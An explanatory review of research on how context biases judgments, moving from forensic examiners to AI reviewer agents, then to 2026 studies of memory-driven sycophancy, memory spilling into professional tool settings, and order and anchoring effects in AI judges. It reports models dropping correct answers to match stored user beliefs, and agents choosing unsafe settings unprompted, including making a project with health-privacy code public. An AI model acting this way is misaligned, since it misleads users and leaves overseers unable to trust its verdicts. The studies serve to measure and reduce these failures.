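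Demanding less evidence therefore helps under some conditions, but Thompson doubts that examiners should do it even then. They hear about the rest of the case from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted, and judging the strength of the whole case is not the examiners' job. He also thinks that legal tradition may forbid putting innocent people at greater risk to get better overall results. He argues that examiners who do adjust their thresholds to the case should at least disclose it.

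At thresholds of 3.00 and 1.25, false identifications account for only about 0.04 of the simulation's 1.61 percentage points of false convictions. The rest come from inconclusive results, which the model turns into convictions half the time if the eyewitness has picked the suspect. If the examiner lowers the identification threshold from 3.00 to 2.00 but leaves the exclusion threshold at 1.25, the false conviction rate rises to about 1.9% on the same assumptions, not 6.3%. Most of the harm in the table therefore comes from examiners no longer excluding innocent people and courts convicting on weak evidence. Thompson presents the model as an illustration of principles, not an estimate of real error rates.

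### A reviewer and its overseer

The same arithmetic applies to a reviewing agent that reports to an overseer. Suppose one in five changes to a project has a defect, so the prior odds of a defect are 1:4. The overseer knows that the author has had several recent defects, and this kind of history is 3 times as common with faulty changes as with sound ones. The reviewer, which hasn't seen the history, rejects the change. In tests, its rejections were 9 times as likely for faulty changes as for sound ones. If the history and the rejection are conditionally independent, the overseer can multiply:

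1/4 × 3 × 9 = 27/4

Odds of 27:4 mean an 87% chance of a defect.

Now suppose the reviewer's memory contained the history. The history made it more inclined to reject, so its rejection is only 4 times as likely for a faulty change as for a sound one. The correct odds are 1/4 × 3 × 4 = 3, or a 75% chance of a defect. An overseer who doesn't know that the reviewer saw the history still multiplies by 9 instead of 4 and puts the chance at 87%.

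Suppose authors with this history submit 700 changes, of which 300 are faulty and 400 are sound. The blind reviewer rejects 45% of the faulty changes (135) and 5% of the sound ones (20), while the informed reviewer rejects 80% of the faulty changes (240) and 20% of the sound ones (80). The informed reviewer is more accurate, with 560 correct decisions to the blind reviewer's 515. But the overseer expects only about 41 of the informed reviewer's 320 rejections to be mistaken, when 80 of them are.

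An overseer who knew the right multiplier would not make this mistake, and might even prefer the informed reviewer if rejecting a sound change is no worse than missing a faulty one. But the multiplier depends on what is in the reviewer's memory at the time, so a developer who tests a reviewer with an empty memory and then deploys it with a full one has measured the wrong multiplier. Thompson raises the same problem about examiners, whose thresholds in a research test may differ from those they use in real cases.

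A partial remedy is to ask for the strength of the evidence instead of a verdict. Many European forensic examiners report a likelihood ratio and leave the conclusion to the court. A code reviewer could similarly report how much more probable the code is if the change is faulty than if it is sound, and the overseer could combine that with the history. The reviewer would then not need a threshold for calling a change faulty, but Thompson cautions that context might still inflate the estimate, and researchers haven't established that examiners' estimates are trustworthy. He recommends blinding examiners whichever way they report.

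### Where the test is hard to apply

Thompson (2020), in *Commentary on Curley et al. Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, calls the commission's definition a "bright-line standard". That description fits fingerprints, where the hypotheses are simple and the evidence is a pair of images, but an agent's work is often less clear-cut.

Some information is both relevant and biasing. Suppose the reviewer learns from a note that an author often forgets to close files. The note passes the test for relevance because it changes which faults the reviewer should expect to find if the change is faulty, whereas a note that "most of this author's changes fail" would only affect the prior. But the note about files might also make the reviewer suspicious of everything else the author writes. Kaye says the commission took no view on what to do in such cases. He suggests that blinding may be justified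 if the information contributes little and the risk of distortion is great. Another option is to withhold the note until the reviewer has recorded a first judgment. A developer can estimate how much the note helps and how much it distorts by running the reviewer with and without it on changes whose faults are known.

The biasing information can also be part of the evidence, as Dror notes. For example, a programmer might write "tested thoroughly, safe to merge" in a code comment. Deleting all comments would remove that reassurance, but also explanations of what the code is meant to do.

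The test also needs stated hypotheses, which many instructions to agents lack. "Review this change" could mean checking whether the program will crash, whether the code follows the project's style, or whether the owner will like it. The owner's taste for short functions is irrelevant to the first question but relevant to the other two. Sikorski and Gebharter find a similar problem with loosely defined research methods, such as interviews and case studies, where it isn't clear what information the method is supposed to use. The commission asked forensic standards bodies to specify what is relevant for each common task, and developers could do the same for routine reviews. An open-ended request, such as one for career advice, may have no fixed set of hypotheses, and then the definition can't be used to decide what is relevant.

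Finally, some agents make the decision themselves. Philosophers have long defended the principle of total evidence, under which people should judge a hypothesis using all the relevant evidence they have. Sikorski and Gebharter argue that the principle fails for a fingerprint examiner, whose result goes to someone else, but that a judge should still follow it. Thompson's 2011 article makes the same distinction in medicine. A physician making a diagnosis should know the patient's history, but in one study, experts who read heart scans raised far more false alarms when they knew the history.

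A coding agent that can merge changes without anyone's approval is in the physician's position. Suppose it judges the code it sees to be twice as probable if the change is faulty as if it is sound. With prior odds of 1:4 for a defect, this evidence raises the odds to 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, or a 33% chance. The author's history triples those odds to 1/4 × 3 × 2 = 3/2, or a 60% chance. If the agent blocks any change that is more likely than not to be faulty, withholding the history makes it merge this one, and no overseer will add the missing information later.

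Such an agent also has to weigh risk against delay, and the user's dislike of delays may be a legitimate reason to accept slightly more risk in a minor change. The user or developer can set the acceptable level of risk in advance, so that the note doesn't change it unnoticed. The agent can then assess the code in a fresh context, without the history or the note, and combine the result with the author's record in a separate step.

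## How memories about a user change answers and actions

Several research groups have tested real models with notes about a user's opinions and habits, similar to the invented example used so far, "the user dislikes delays". Some measured whether the notes change a model's answers, and others measured whether they change its actions, where a note can alter a setting that nobody checks.

### Questions with an agreed answer

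Language models are often sycophantic, meaning they agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers usually test for this by putting the user's opinion in the same conversation as the question. Bensal and colleagues tested whether an opinion from an earlier conversation still affects a model's answers after passing through a memory system. Their benchmark, MIST, takes 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 on everyday moral choices from existing datasets. Each moral question offers two actions, and people broadly agree on which is right because the source dataset left out norms that people found controversial.

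For each question, a language model invented a user whose mistaken belief favoured a particular wrong answer. Two models then acted out a conversation in which the user stuck to the belief and an assistant politely corrected it. The model under test answered the question in five conditions: with no other context, after the full conversation, and with notes that each of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had made from the conversation.

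The main measure is

sycophancy = P(y = w | y₀ = c)

where y₀ is the model's answer to the question alone, y is its answer with the added text, c is the correct answer and w is the wrong answer that the user's belief favours. It is the share of initially correct answers that switch to the user's answer. Leaving out the questions that the model got wrong from the start separates the effect of the user's belief from ordinary ignorance.

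These are the results for GPT-5.2, averaged over five runs:

| What the model saw | Moral: accuracy | Moral: sycophancy | Science: accuracy | Science: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 94.8% | 1.0% | 87.9% | 1.3% |
| Full conversation | 89.7% | 5.7% | 87.9% | 1.1% |
| Mem0 notes | 55.7% | 41.2% | 85.7% | 3.5% |
| MemOS notes | 62.3% | 34.3% | 86.3% | 2.6% |
| Zep notes | 78.6% | 18.1% | 85.7% | 3.7% |

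With no added text, GPT-5.2 got about 190 of the 200 moral questions right. It switched to the user's answer on about 11 of those after reading the whole conversation, and on about 78 after reading Mem0's notes. Its accuracy with Mem0's notes was 55.7%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two actions. Chance variation explains very little of the switching, since the model switched only 1.0% of the time with no added text.

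The other four models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax 2.5. On moral questions, their sycophancy ranged from 2% to 16% with the full conversation and from 40% to 70% with Mem0's notes. The experiments date from March 2026, so they don't cover the strongest models of December.

The effect on science questions was much smaller. For MemOS, the increase relative to the full conversation wasn't statistically significant when the researchers compared answers question by question. The effects may differ because the user's moral view pointed directly to one of two actions, whereas a misconception about chemistry may not point so directly to one of four answers. A model may also treat a user's values as relevant to a moral question, but it has no such reason to defer to the user on how DNA bases pair. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because the science questions were harder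 for GPT-5.2.

### Corrections that the notes leave out

In one simulated conversation, a user argued that changing a diaper could wait if the baby wasn't upset. She eventually conceded that prompt changes matter for the baby's skin, though she still defended a short delay. Mem0's note described a busy mother who thinks a delay is fine if the baby isn't crying, and left out her concession and the assistant's advice. The model then had to choose what a different mother should do when she notices a smell while putting her baby in the car, and it switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

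To see how much of the assistant's side survives in memory, Bensal and colleagues varied how the conversation went. The table gives GPT-5.2's sycophancy on moral questions:

| Earlier conversation | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant agrees with the mistaken user | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| Assistant objects, user persists | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
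| Assistant objects, user accepts the correction | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

Mem0's results were almost the same whether the assistant had endorsed the mistake or firmly rejected it. Zep's notes include some of what the assistant said, and its rate fell by more than a third when the assistant objected. All three systems did much better when the user conceded, presumably because the notes then recorded the user's new opinion.

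The top row also shows how one lapse can lead to another. If an assistant agrees with a false claim, a memory system may store the claim as a background fact or a standing way of working. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this persistent sycophancy and provides 1,600 tasks for tracing it from the first conversation to later ones.

Figures from Bensal and colleagues suggest that presentation matters nearly as much as extraction, which they blame for most of the problem. They varied the text the model read and the prompt around it separately. On moral questions, notes led to 31.2% sycophancy in the usual memory prompt, which introduces them as memories, and 20.0% in the ordinary chat prompt. The full conversation, including corrections, led to 21.4% in the memory prompt and about 6% in the ordinary chat prompt. Calling a text a memory therefore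 seems to make the model give the user's opinion more weight, even when nothing has been left out.

The researchers tried three remedies on Mem0, again with GPT-5.2. Warning in the prompt that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions lowered sycophancy on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%. Relabelling the assistant's messages as the user's, so that Mem0 extracted notes from them too, lowered it to 20.3%. Replacing the notes with a short prose summary of what the user and the assistant had said lowered it to 12.8%. The last two remedies did not reduce accuracy on a separate test of recall from long conversations. Accuracy was 73.6% with ordinary Mem0, 72.6% with the warning, 75.2% with the assistant's messages and 75.7% with summaries.

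None of the three is ready for use. Relabelling the assistant's messages produces notes in which the user seems to hold two contradictory views. The summaries have no way to reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse as conversations accumulate. Even at 12.8%, the model switched to the user's answer about twice as often as when given the original conversation.

Screening out the harmful notes may also be hard. The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether the model would abandon a correct answer, using the question, the notes or both, and most predicted poorly. This suggests that harmful notes don't look obviously different from harmless ones, but the evidence is weak because the classifiers were small and were trained on only a few hundred questions.

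Memory can also correct a model's mistakes. When the simulated user was right, GPT-5.2 with Mem0's notes corrected its answers to 87% of the moral questions it had got wrong on its own, compared with 72% with the full conversation. On science questions, it corrected 38% to 43% with the three memory systems and 40% with the full conversation. The moral figures rest on only about ten questions, because GPT-5.2 got so few wrong, but they fit the other results, in which the notes move the model towards whatever the user believes. A user who is usually right will get more accurate answers this way, but those answers won't be an independent check on the user's beliefs, just as Kukucka's amateur is accurate only because he repeats the DNA result.

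### Two weeks of real conversations

MIST's users are simulated, and each conversation is about the belief that the later question tests. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions. Each student sent 90 messages on average, or about 34,000 tokens including the replies.

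The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o scored the answers, and its scores matched the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

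Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation, and with a memory profile that a language model had distilled from that conversation. The changes below are in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
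| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from, as in MIST. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had a larger effect than the facts about the student. A system that stores the same facts without that instruction might do better.

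Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern, but its result is less reliable. Long contexts sometimes made it produce gibberish, and the researchers discarded 38% of the students' conversations for that model. GPT-5.1 resisted both kinds of context, so the effect isn't inevitable. Its successor, GPT-5.2, was still very sycophantic on MIST's moral questions, so a model that passes one test of this kind may fail another.

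The researchers also tried a control using conversations about facts and writing tasks that contained nothing about the student. Sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The increase for GPT 4.1 Mini matched the effect of the student's own conversation. Some apparent deference to a particular user may therefore come from simply having a long context. The memory profiles had no equivalent control, such as a profile of somebody else.

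A second experiment tested for a subtler change, whether models' political explanations move towards a user's views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each proposed and explained government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversation in the context. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their own politics. On average, the conversation made no significant difference. But unlike flattery, this kind of tailoring requires the model to know the user's politics. When a model could infer a student's views accurately, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to those views than when it could infer nothing.

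### Memories that spill into other subjects

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on a wider range of memories. It used 200 cases to test for cross-domain leakage, where memories from one part of a user's life intrude on a question about another. Another 200 tested for sycophancy, where a stored belief or trait makes the model agree when it should be objective. The median failure rates were 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates, at 4% and 59%.

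Two features of the test push these figures up. The researchers used an automated search to find memories and questions that caused failures, and they counted a case as failed if any one of three answers failed. If every case had the same chance p of failing on a single answer, a 53% rate would mean

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.53

which gives p = 0.22. If some cases always fail and the rest never do, the single-answer rate is 53%. The true figure lies somewhere between the two. The content of the memories clearly mattered, because swapping memories at random between cases cut the leakage rate by a factor of 2 to 12.

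Another 100 cases tested whether models used a memory when they should. Claude Opus 4.5 was best at this, failing only 2% of the time, but it failed 87.5% of the sycophancy cases. GPT-4o leaked in only 13% of cases, but it failed to make full use of helpful memories in 53%. A low leakage rate can therefore mean that a model ignores its memory.

Memories can also carry a user's opinions about other people into decisions about them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, wrote 3,776 scenarios in which an agent scores people out of 100, for example on salary or creditworthiness. The people in each comparison differ in only one attribute, such as race, age or religion. Beforehand, a simulated user asked the agent up to 100 ordinary exam questions and wrapped as many as 30% of them in prejudiced anecdotes. The measure of bias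 is the spread between groups' average scores:

GBV = √[(1/K) Σ (s_k − s̄)²]

where K is the number of groups, s_k is the average score of group k and s̄ is the mean of those averages. A fair agent would score zero.

With anecdotes in 30% of the questions, the spread grew by 5.65 points over 80 exchanges for DeepSeek-V3.1 with Mem0, but by only 0.72 for Claude Haiku 3. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash also stayed fairly stable. When the anecdotes concerned only one attribute, bias rose in about 70% of the comparisons involving other attributes. Chance would produce increases in about half, so this is evidence of some spillover, though not in every case. Prejudice about age often reduced the other gaps. Growth fell by 43% to 55% when a separate DeepSeek-V3.1 model, with no memory of the conversations, labelled biased memories before the agent used them. A much smaller Llama model gave no reliable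 improvement in the same role.

### Settings in professional tools

A user can read a bad answer and disagree with it, but an agent's tool calls often run without anyone inspecting the settings, and some can't be undone. MEMDRIFT, the three-way comparison by Dabas and colleagues, tests whether personal habits affect those settings. It pairs each of five habits (impatience, thrift, minimalism, comfort with risk and self-reliance) with each of seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and law, and has three tasks for each pair.

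The table gives the share of critical settings that got worse with each kind of memory, and the difference between the two (drift), when the researchers placed all the memories directly in the prompt:

| Model | Neutral memories (r_n) | Biased memories (r_b) | Drift (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
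| Kimi K2.5 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

These are worst-case figures from tasks built to maximise drift, so a rate of 0.83 doesn't mean that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets 83% of critical settings wrong in ordinary use. It might drift in one real call in ten or one in ten thousand, depending on how often a user's habits correspond to a tool's settings. Dabas and colleagues say that nobody has measured this. The tasks were designed to mislead GPT-5.2, but six of the other seven models drifted more, so the weakness isn't limited to GPT-5.2.

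Some of the drift may have come from matching words. The model that wrote the memories had access to the tool's description, so it could include a word such as "quick" that was also the name of a bad setting. To test this, the researchers gave each task memories written for another task about the same habit, and checked that these shared no words with the new request or the names of the new tool's settings. Drift fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4, so matching words accounted for only a small part of Gemini's drift but more than half of GPT-5.4's. The results with swapped memories are probably a better guide to accidental drift, because real users don't choose their words to match a tool's settings.

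A few biased memories among many neutral ones may be enough to make a model choose bad settings. In the tasks about impatience, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate of bad settings rose from 0.07 when all the memories were neutral to 0.88 when a quarter were biased, and barely rose as the biased share grew further. GPT-5.4's rate rose more gradually, reaching 0.31 when all the memories were biased.

The researchers also passed the habits through three memory systems (Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem) in simulated conversations. The rate of bad settings was between 0.35 and 0.41 for GPT-5.4 and between 0.71 and 0.73 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, somewhat lower than when the memories were placed directly in the prompt. The systems often dropped a habit's personal context and stored it as a general rule, so a remark about eating quickly could become a preference for quick checks. This was a stress test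 too, because the simulated user was told to state each habit in a form that would survive summarising.

*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar increase for agents with memory systems, from 5.1% of cases without memory to over 50% with it. Sycophancy failures roughly doubled. The two papers share an author, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

To see whether real tools have vulnerable settings, Dabas and colleagues used a language model to scan the descriptions of 6,062 publicly listed tools, and it flagged 608 (10%). They then tried to induce drift in GPT-5.2 on copies of 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one case, memories of a relaxed attitude to risk led the model to make a new software project public even though it contained code subject to American health privacy law. As before,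 the researchers tailored the memories to the tools, so the 10% is an estimate of the share of tools on which someone could induce drift with tailored memories.

An agent could avoid some of these errors by asking the user which setting to choose. When the researchers let seven of the models reply in ordinary text instead of forcing a tool call, six asked for clarification in at most 11% of responses, and the seventh, Kimi K2.5, asked in 32%.

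### What the memories do inside the model

The models acted almost as if a user's note about skimming novels were an instruction. Dabas and colleagues looked for the cause inside Llama 3.3, whose internal workings are open to inspection. They wrote out each tool call up to a critical setting, so that the next word the model produced would be its choice for that setting. At that point they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

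They first ran the model with an explicit instruction to show a habit, such as haste, and then with an instruction to do the opposite. Subtracting the average activations in the second case from those in the first gives a steering vector, v, which points in the direction of haste. They then measured how far a set of memories M moved the activations in that direction:

π = (a_M − a_0) · v / ‖v‖

where a_M is the activation with the memories and a_0 the activation without any. A positive value means that the memories moved the model the same way as the explicit instruction. Biased memories did so more than neutral ones for all five habits.

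The researchers next pushed the activations in the opposite direction during 66 tool calls in which biased memories had led the model to choose the wrong setting. This restored the correct setting in 49 of them (74%). The result is good evidence that the direction affects the choice, but weaker evidence that memories work mainly through it, because pushing a model away from haste could make it more careful regardless of what had made it hasty.

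They also measured attention, the weight the model gives each part of its input when it produces the next word. Biased memories received more attention than neutral ones, which left less for the tool's description, the user's request and the part of the call already written. Notes that shared words with the setting received the most. Replacing those words with synonyms reduced drift from 0.33 to 0.24, so shared vocabulary explains some, but not most, of Llama's drift. Other models may work differently internally.

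### Two defences and their costs

Dabas and colleagues tried two defences. The first added an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to judge whether each memory was relevant and ignore those that weren't. For GPT-5.4, the rate of bad settings fell from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 for neutral memories, so the model was still using memories it had been told to ignore.

In the second defence, a small model, Qwen3-8B, filtered out memories irrelevant to the user's request before the agent saw them. It removed every biased memory in MEMDRIFT, but this test was easy because the memories all concerned private life and the tasks all concerned work. The researchers then adapted 50 harder cases from PersistBench, in which a memory's relevance is less obvious. For example, a note that a user follows the ethics of Peter Singer, a philosopher known for defending animals, matters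 for planning meals because it suggests that the user is vegetarian. On these cases the filter kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones.

Pulipaka and colleagues found the same trade-off. Their software admitted a memory only if its similarity to the question passed a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0% to 60% cut leakage from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. When a language model chose the memories instead, leakage fell to 31% and failures to use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%, but sycophancy hardly changed. This is understandable, since a user's opinion on the subject of a question looks relevant to it.

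A milder approach keeps all the memories but sorts them by subject, such as health or work, instead of giving the model one flat list. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in Language Models via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues found that sorting memories into fixed categories reduced leakage on PersistBench in six of seven frontier models.

Dabas and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from training, in which developers reward models heavily for personalising their answers and rarely penalise them for using a memory where it doesn't belong. Results from *BenchPreS*, which tests whether models apply a user's preferences when writing to other people, are consistent with this. Models that followed preferences more strongly also applied them more often where they were inappropriate. Dabas and colleagues propose adding cases like MEMDRIFT's to training, with a penalty for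 drift, but they haven't tested whether that would teach a model to recognise when a memory belongs.

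## How earlier verdicts in a conversation change the next verdict

A reviewing agent with no notes about its user can still be influenced by its own earlier decisions. If it reviews eleven code changes in one conversation, it can see its ten earlier verdicts when it judges the last change. It may also see an earlier verdict on the same change, if the author has revised and resubmitted it. Experiments suggest that verdicts on other items often push the next verdict the opposite way, whereas a low score for an earlier version of the same item tends to pull the new score down.

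### Why judges see many items at once

Developers put many items in one conversation mainly to save money. Every request to a model must include the instructions, so sending 25 items with one copy of the instructions costs less than sending 25 separate requests. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a study of text labelling which found that this cut token costs by more than 80% and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

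The saving comes with an assumption that each verdict is independent of the other items. Xie and Alanwar call a judge separable if

Y_i(c) = Y_i(c′)

for every item i and any two contexts c and c′. Y_i is the verdict on the item, and its context consists of the other items in the prompt, their order and the item's own position. Nothing in an ordinary language model enforces this. When it writes its twelfth verdict, it has already read the other 24 items and its own first eleven verdicts.

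Xie and Alanwar had five small models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, Granite-3.3-8B and GLM-4-9B) check 2,000 online comments for harm and grade 2,000 school science answers, in random batches of 25. Sorting the same items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items' labels or rewording the instructions, changed at most 8.4%. Four larger models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families changed 6% to 15% of their decisions when the batches changed. New batches changed only 3% to 4% of the small models' star ratings for restaurant and shop reviews, probably because a review usually makes the customer's opinion obvious.

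An accuracy test can miss these effects because some verdicts get better while others get worse. In the five small models, a standard measure of agreement with human labels barely changed. If a judge approves an item in a share p of random batches, its verdicts on that item in two random batches will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For an item approved nine times out of ten, that probability is 18%.

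The researchers also separated the effect of the earlier verdicts from the effect of the other items' text. They stopped a model just before it wrote a verdict and replaced its earlier verdicts with ones from another batch, but kept the text the same. This changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Replacing the text and keeping the verdicts changed 9% to 26%. Some of these changes may have happened only because the verdicts no longer matched their items, which could confuse a model, but a model's own answers clearly affect what it writes next.

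### Approvals that make the next approval less likely

In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each read the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders and accepted or rejected them one by one. Gemini was more likely to accept a proposal right after rejecting one (73.0%) than right after accepting one (66.6%).

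Up to 3.4 points (1/29) of that 6.4-point gap could arise because, after a judge has seen a good proposal, the 29 that remain are slightly worse on average. But when Li and Ding fitted a statistical model that controlled for each proposal's quality, an acceptance still made the next acceptance less likely for all three judges. For Claude Haiku 4.5, acceptances up to three proposals earlier had this effect.

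Older models did something similar. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models to rate how relevant passages were to a search query. The models mostly scored the same passages lower after highly relevant passages than after irrelevant ones, but the larger Llama 2 model did the reverse in the longest batches.

A judge may be comparing each item with the ones it has just seen, or it may be avoiding long runs of the same answer, as people do. Either would make a reviewer that has rejected ten changes more likely to approve the eleventh.

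### Histories full of "yes" or "no"

An experiment run mainly in March 2026 used deliberately constructed histories of this kind and collected 84,088 responses from 12 models: GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two Gemini models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and three Qwen models. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items, such as whether some code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate or whether a meal was healthy. The model judged each item in a fresh context and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts. These earlier verdicts were all correct, and were either about 90% "yes", about 90% "no" or evenly split.

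For the lopsided histories, the bias score is

B = P(v | history) − P(v | fresh context)

where v is the verdict that dominates the history. Its average over all the histories was −0.054, a shift of about five percentage points. A model's most common answer to an item changed in 15% of comparisons overall and in 29% of those about code.

The direction of the shift is in doubt. The paper interprets negative scores as shifts towards "no" and concludes that models follow the history. But by its own formula, a negative score after mostly "no" verdicts means the models said "no" less often. In one of its examples, GPT-4.1 Nano judged the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" inappropriate in all ten fresh contexts, but appropriate in all ten runs after a mostly negative history.

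The code-review figures support the same conclusion. In fresh contexts, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B gave "yes" a probability of only 13% and 14%. Histories of mostly negative verdicts shifted their answers by an average of 32 to 39 points. "Yes" could not fall that far, so some answers must have moved toward "yes".

On this reading, models moved towards "yes" by about 11 points after mostly negative histories and by about 5 after mostly positive ones. That would fit Li and Ding's result, in which approvals were more common after rejections than after approvals. Negative histories have a stronger effect on either reading. Ignoring direction, they shifted answers by 17 points on average, compared with 11 for positive histories.

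Close calls were affected most, as with fingerprint examiners. The average score was −0.135 for items on which a model was very unsure in a fresh context, and −0.041 for items on which it gave the same answer every time.

Five earlier verdicts shifted answers about as much as fifty, and it made no difference whether five lopsided verdicts came at the start, at the end or throughout a longer conversation. Clearing the conversation every 20 items would therefore do little good. The experiment didn't test fewer than five verdicts. However, in a follow-up that measured probabilities directly, the effect on Llama 3.2 3B grew between five and fifty verdicts.

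Histories of balanced verdicts shifted answers by 10 points, almost as much as the mostly negative ones. Much of the effect may therefore come from having made any earlier judgments. The researcher tested this on two models reviewing code by replacing the balanced verdicts with 50 trivia questions and answers. The shift fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B. A long conversation alone therefore explains some of the effect, but less than earlier judging does.

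The size of the overall effect is also uncertain. The effect size (the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts) is −0.17, which is small. But about 7% of responses contained no clear "yes" or "no", and the effect size could be anywhere from −0.03 to −0.32 depending on how one fills them in. The five annotators who labelled the items agreed poorly about code, with a score of 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes it hard to say which code samples were ambiguous, but it doesn't affect the comparison between a model's answers with and without a history.

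### A low score for the same item

A resubmitted code change may come with an earlier version's score. That score can cause anchoring, in which a previously seen number or verdict pulls a new judgment toward it. In the classic demonstration by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what share of African countries were in the United Nations. Those who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25%, while those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%.

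Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight models on 20 fixed texts, including summaries, code reviews, stories and factual answers. Each model scored the texts from 0 to 5 under three conditions. The prompt included no history in the first, identified the text as a revision in the second, and added an attempt number and a prior score in the third. The prior score was a random number below the pass mark of 4.0, so it carried no information about the text, but the models were not told this.

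The table compares the third condition with the first:

| Model | Change in average score | Change in share of texts passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

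The two larger Llama models were barely affected, and chance could explain their changes in pass rate. Size doesn't explain this, because one has 8 billion parameters and the other 70 billion, and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 were much more easily influenced. Gemma 2's results show that a small change in score can change many decisions if many texts are near the pass mark. Code review was the least affected of the four tasks, with an average drop of 0.05 points, but in the March experiment it was the most affected of three.

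These results don't show that the prior score itself caused the change, because the third condition also added an attempt number. In a closer look at one story, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 with no history to 4.80 when it was told that the story was a revision, and to 4.36 when it was also given a prior score. A prior score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, whereas anchoring would have lowered the score more for the 1.0. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to have responded to the fact that an earlier attempt had failed. On one summary, though, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score.

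A prior score and a run of verdicts on other items therefore probably affect judges differently. The run of verdicts seems to change the standard judges apply to the next item. Judges appear to treat the prior score as information about the specific text being judged, and most lowered their scores accordingly.

### Wrong labels in a real system

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three classes by whether they complied with the rules. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 48 of those 222 when it couldn't see the classifier's label. Showing it the wrong label and the details that came with it reduced that number to 25, a 48% drop.

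The other 219 messages had correct labels, and the researchers attached a wrong one to each. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76% to 68%. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly on its own.

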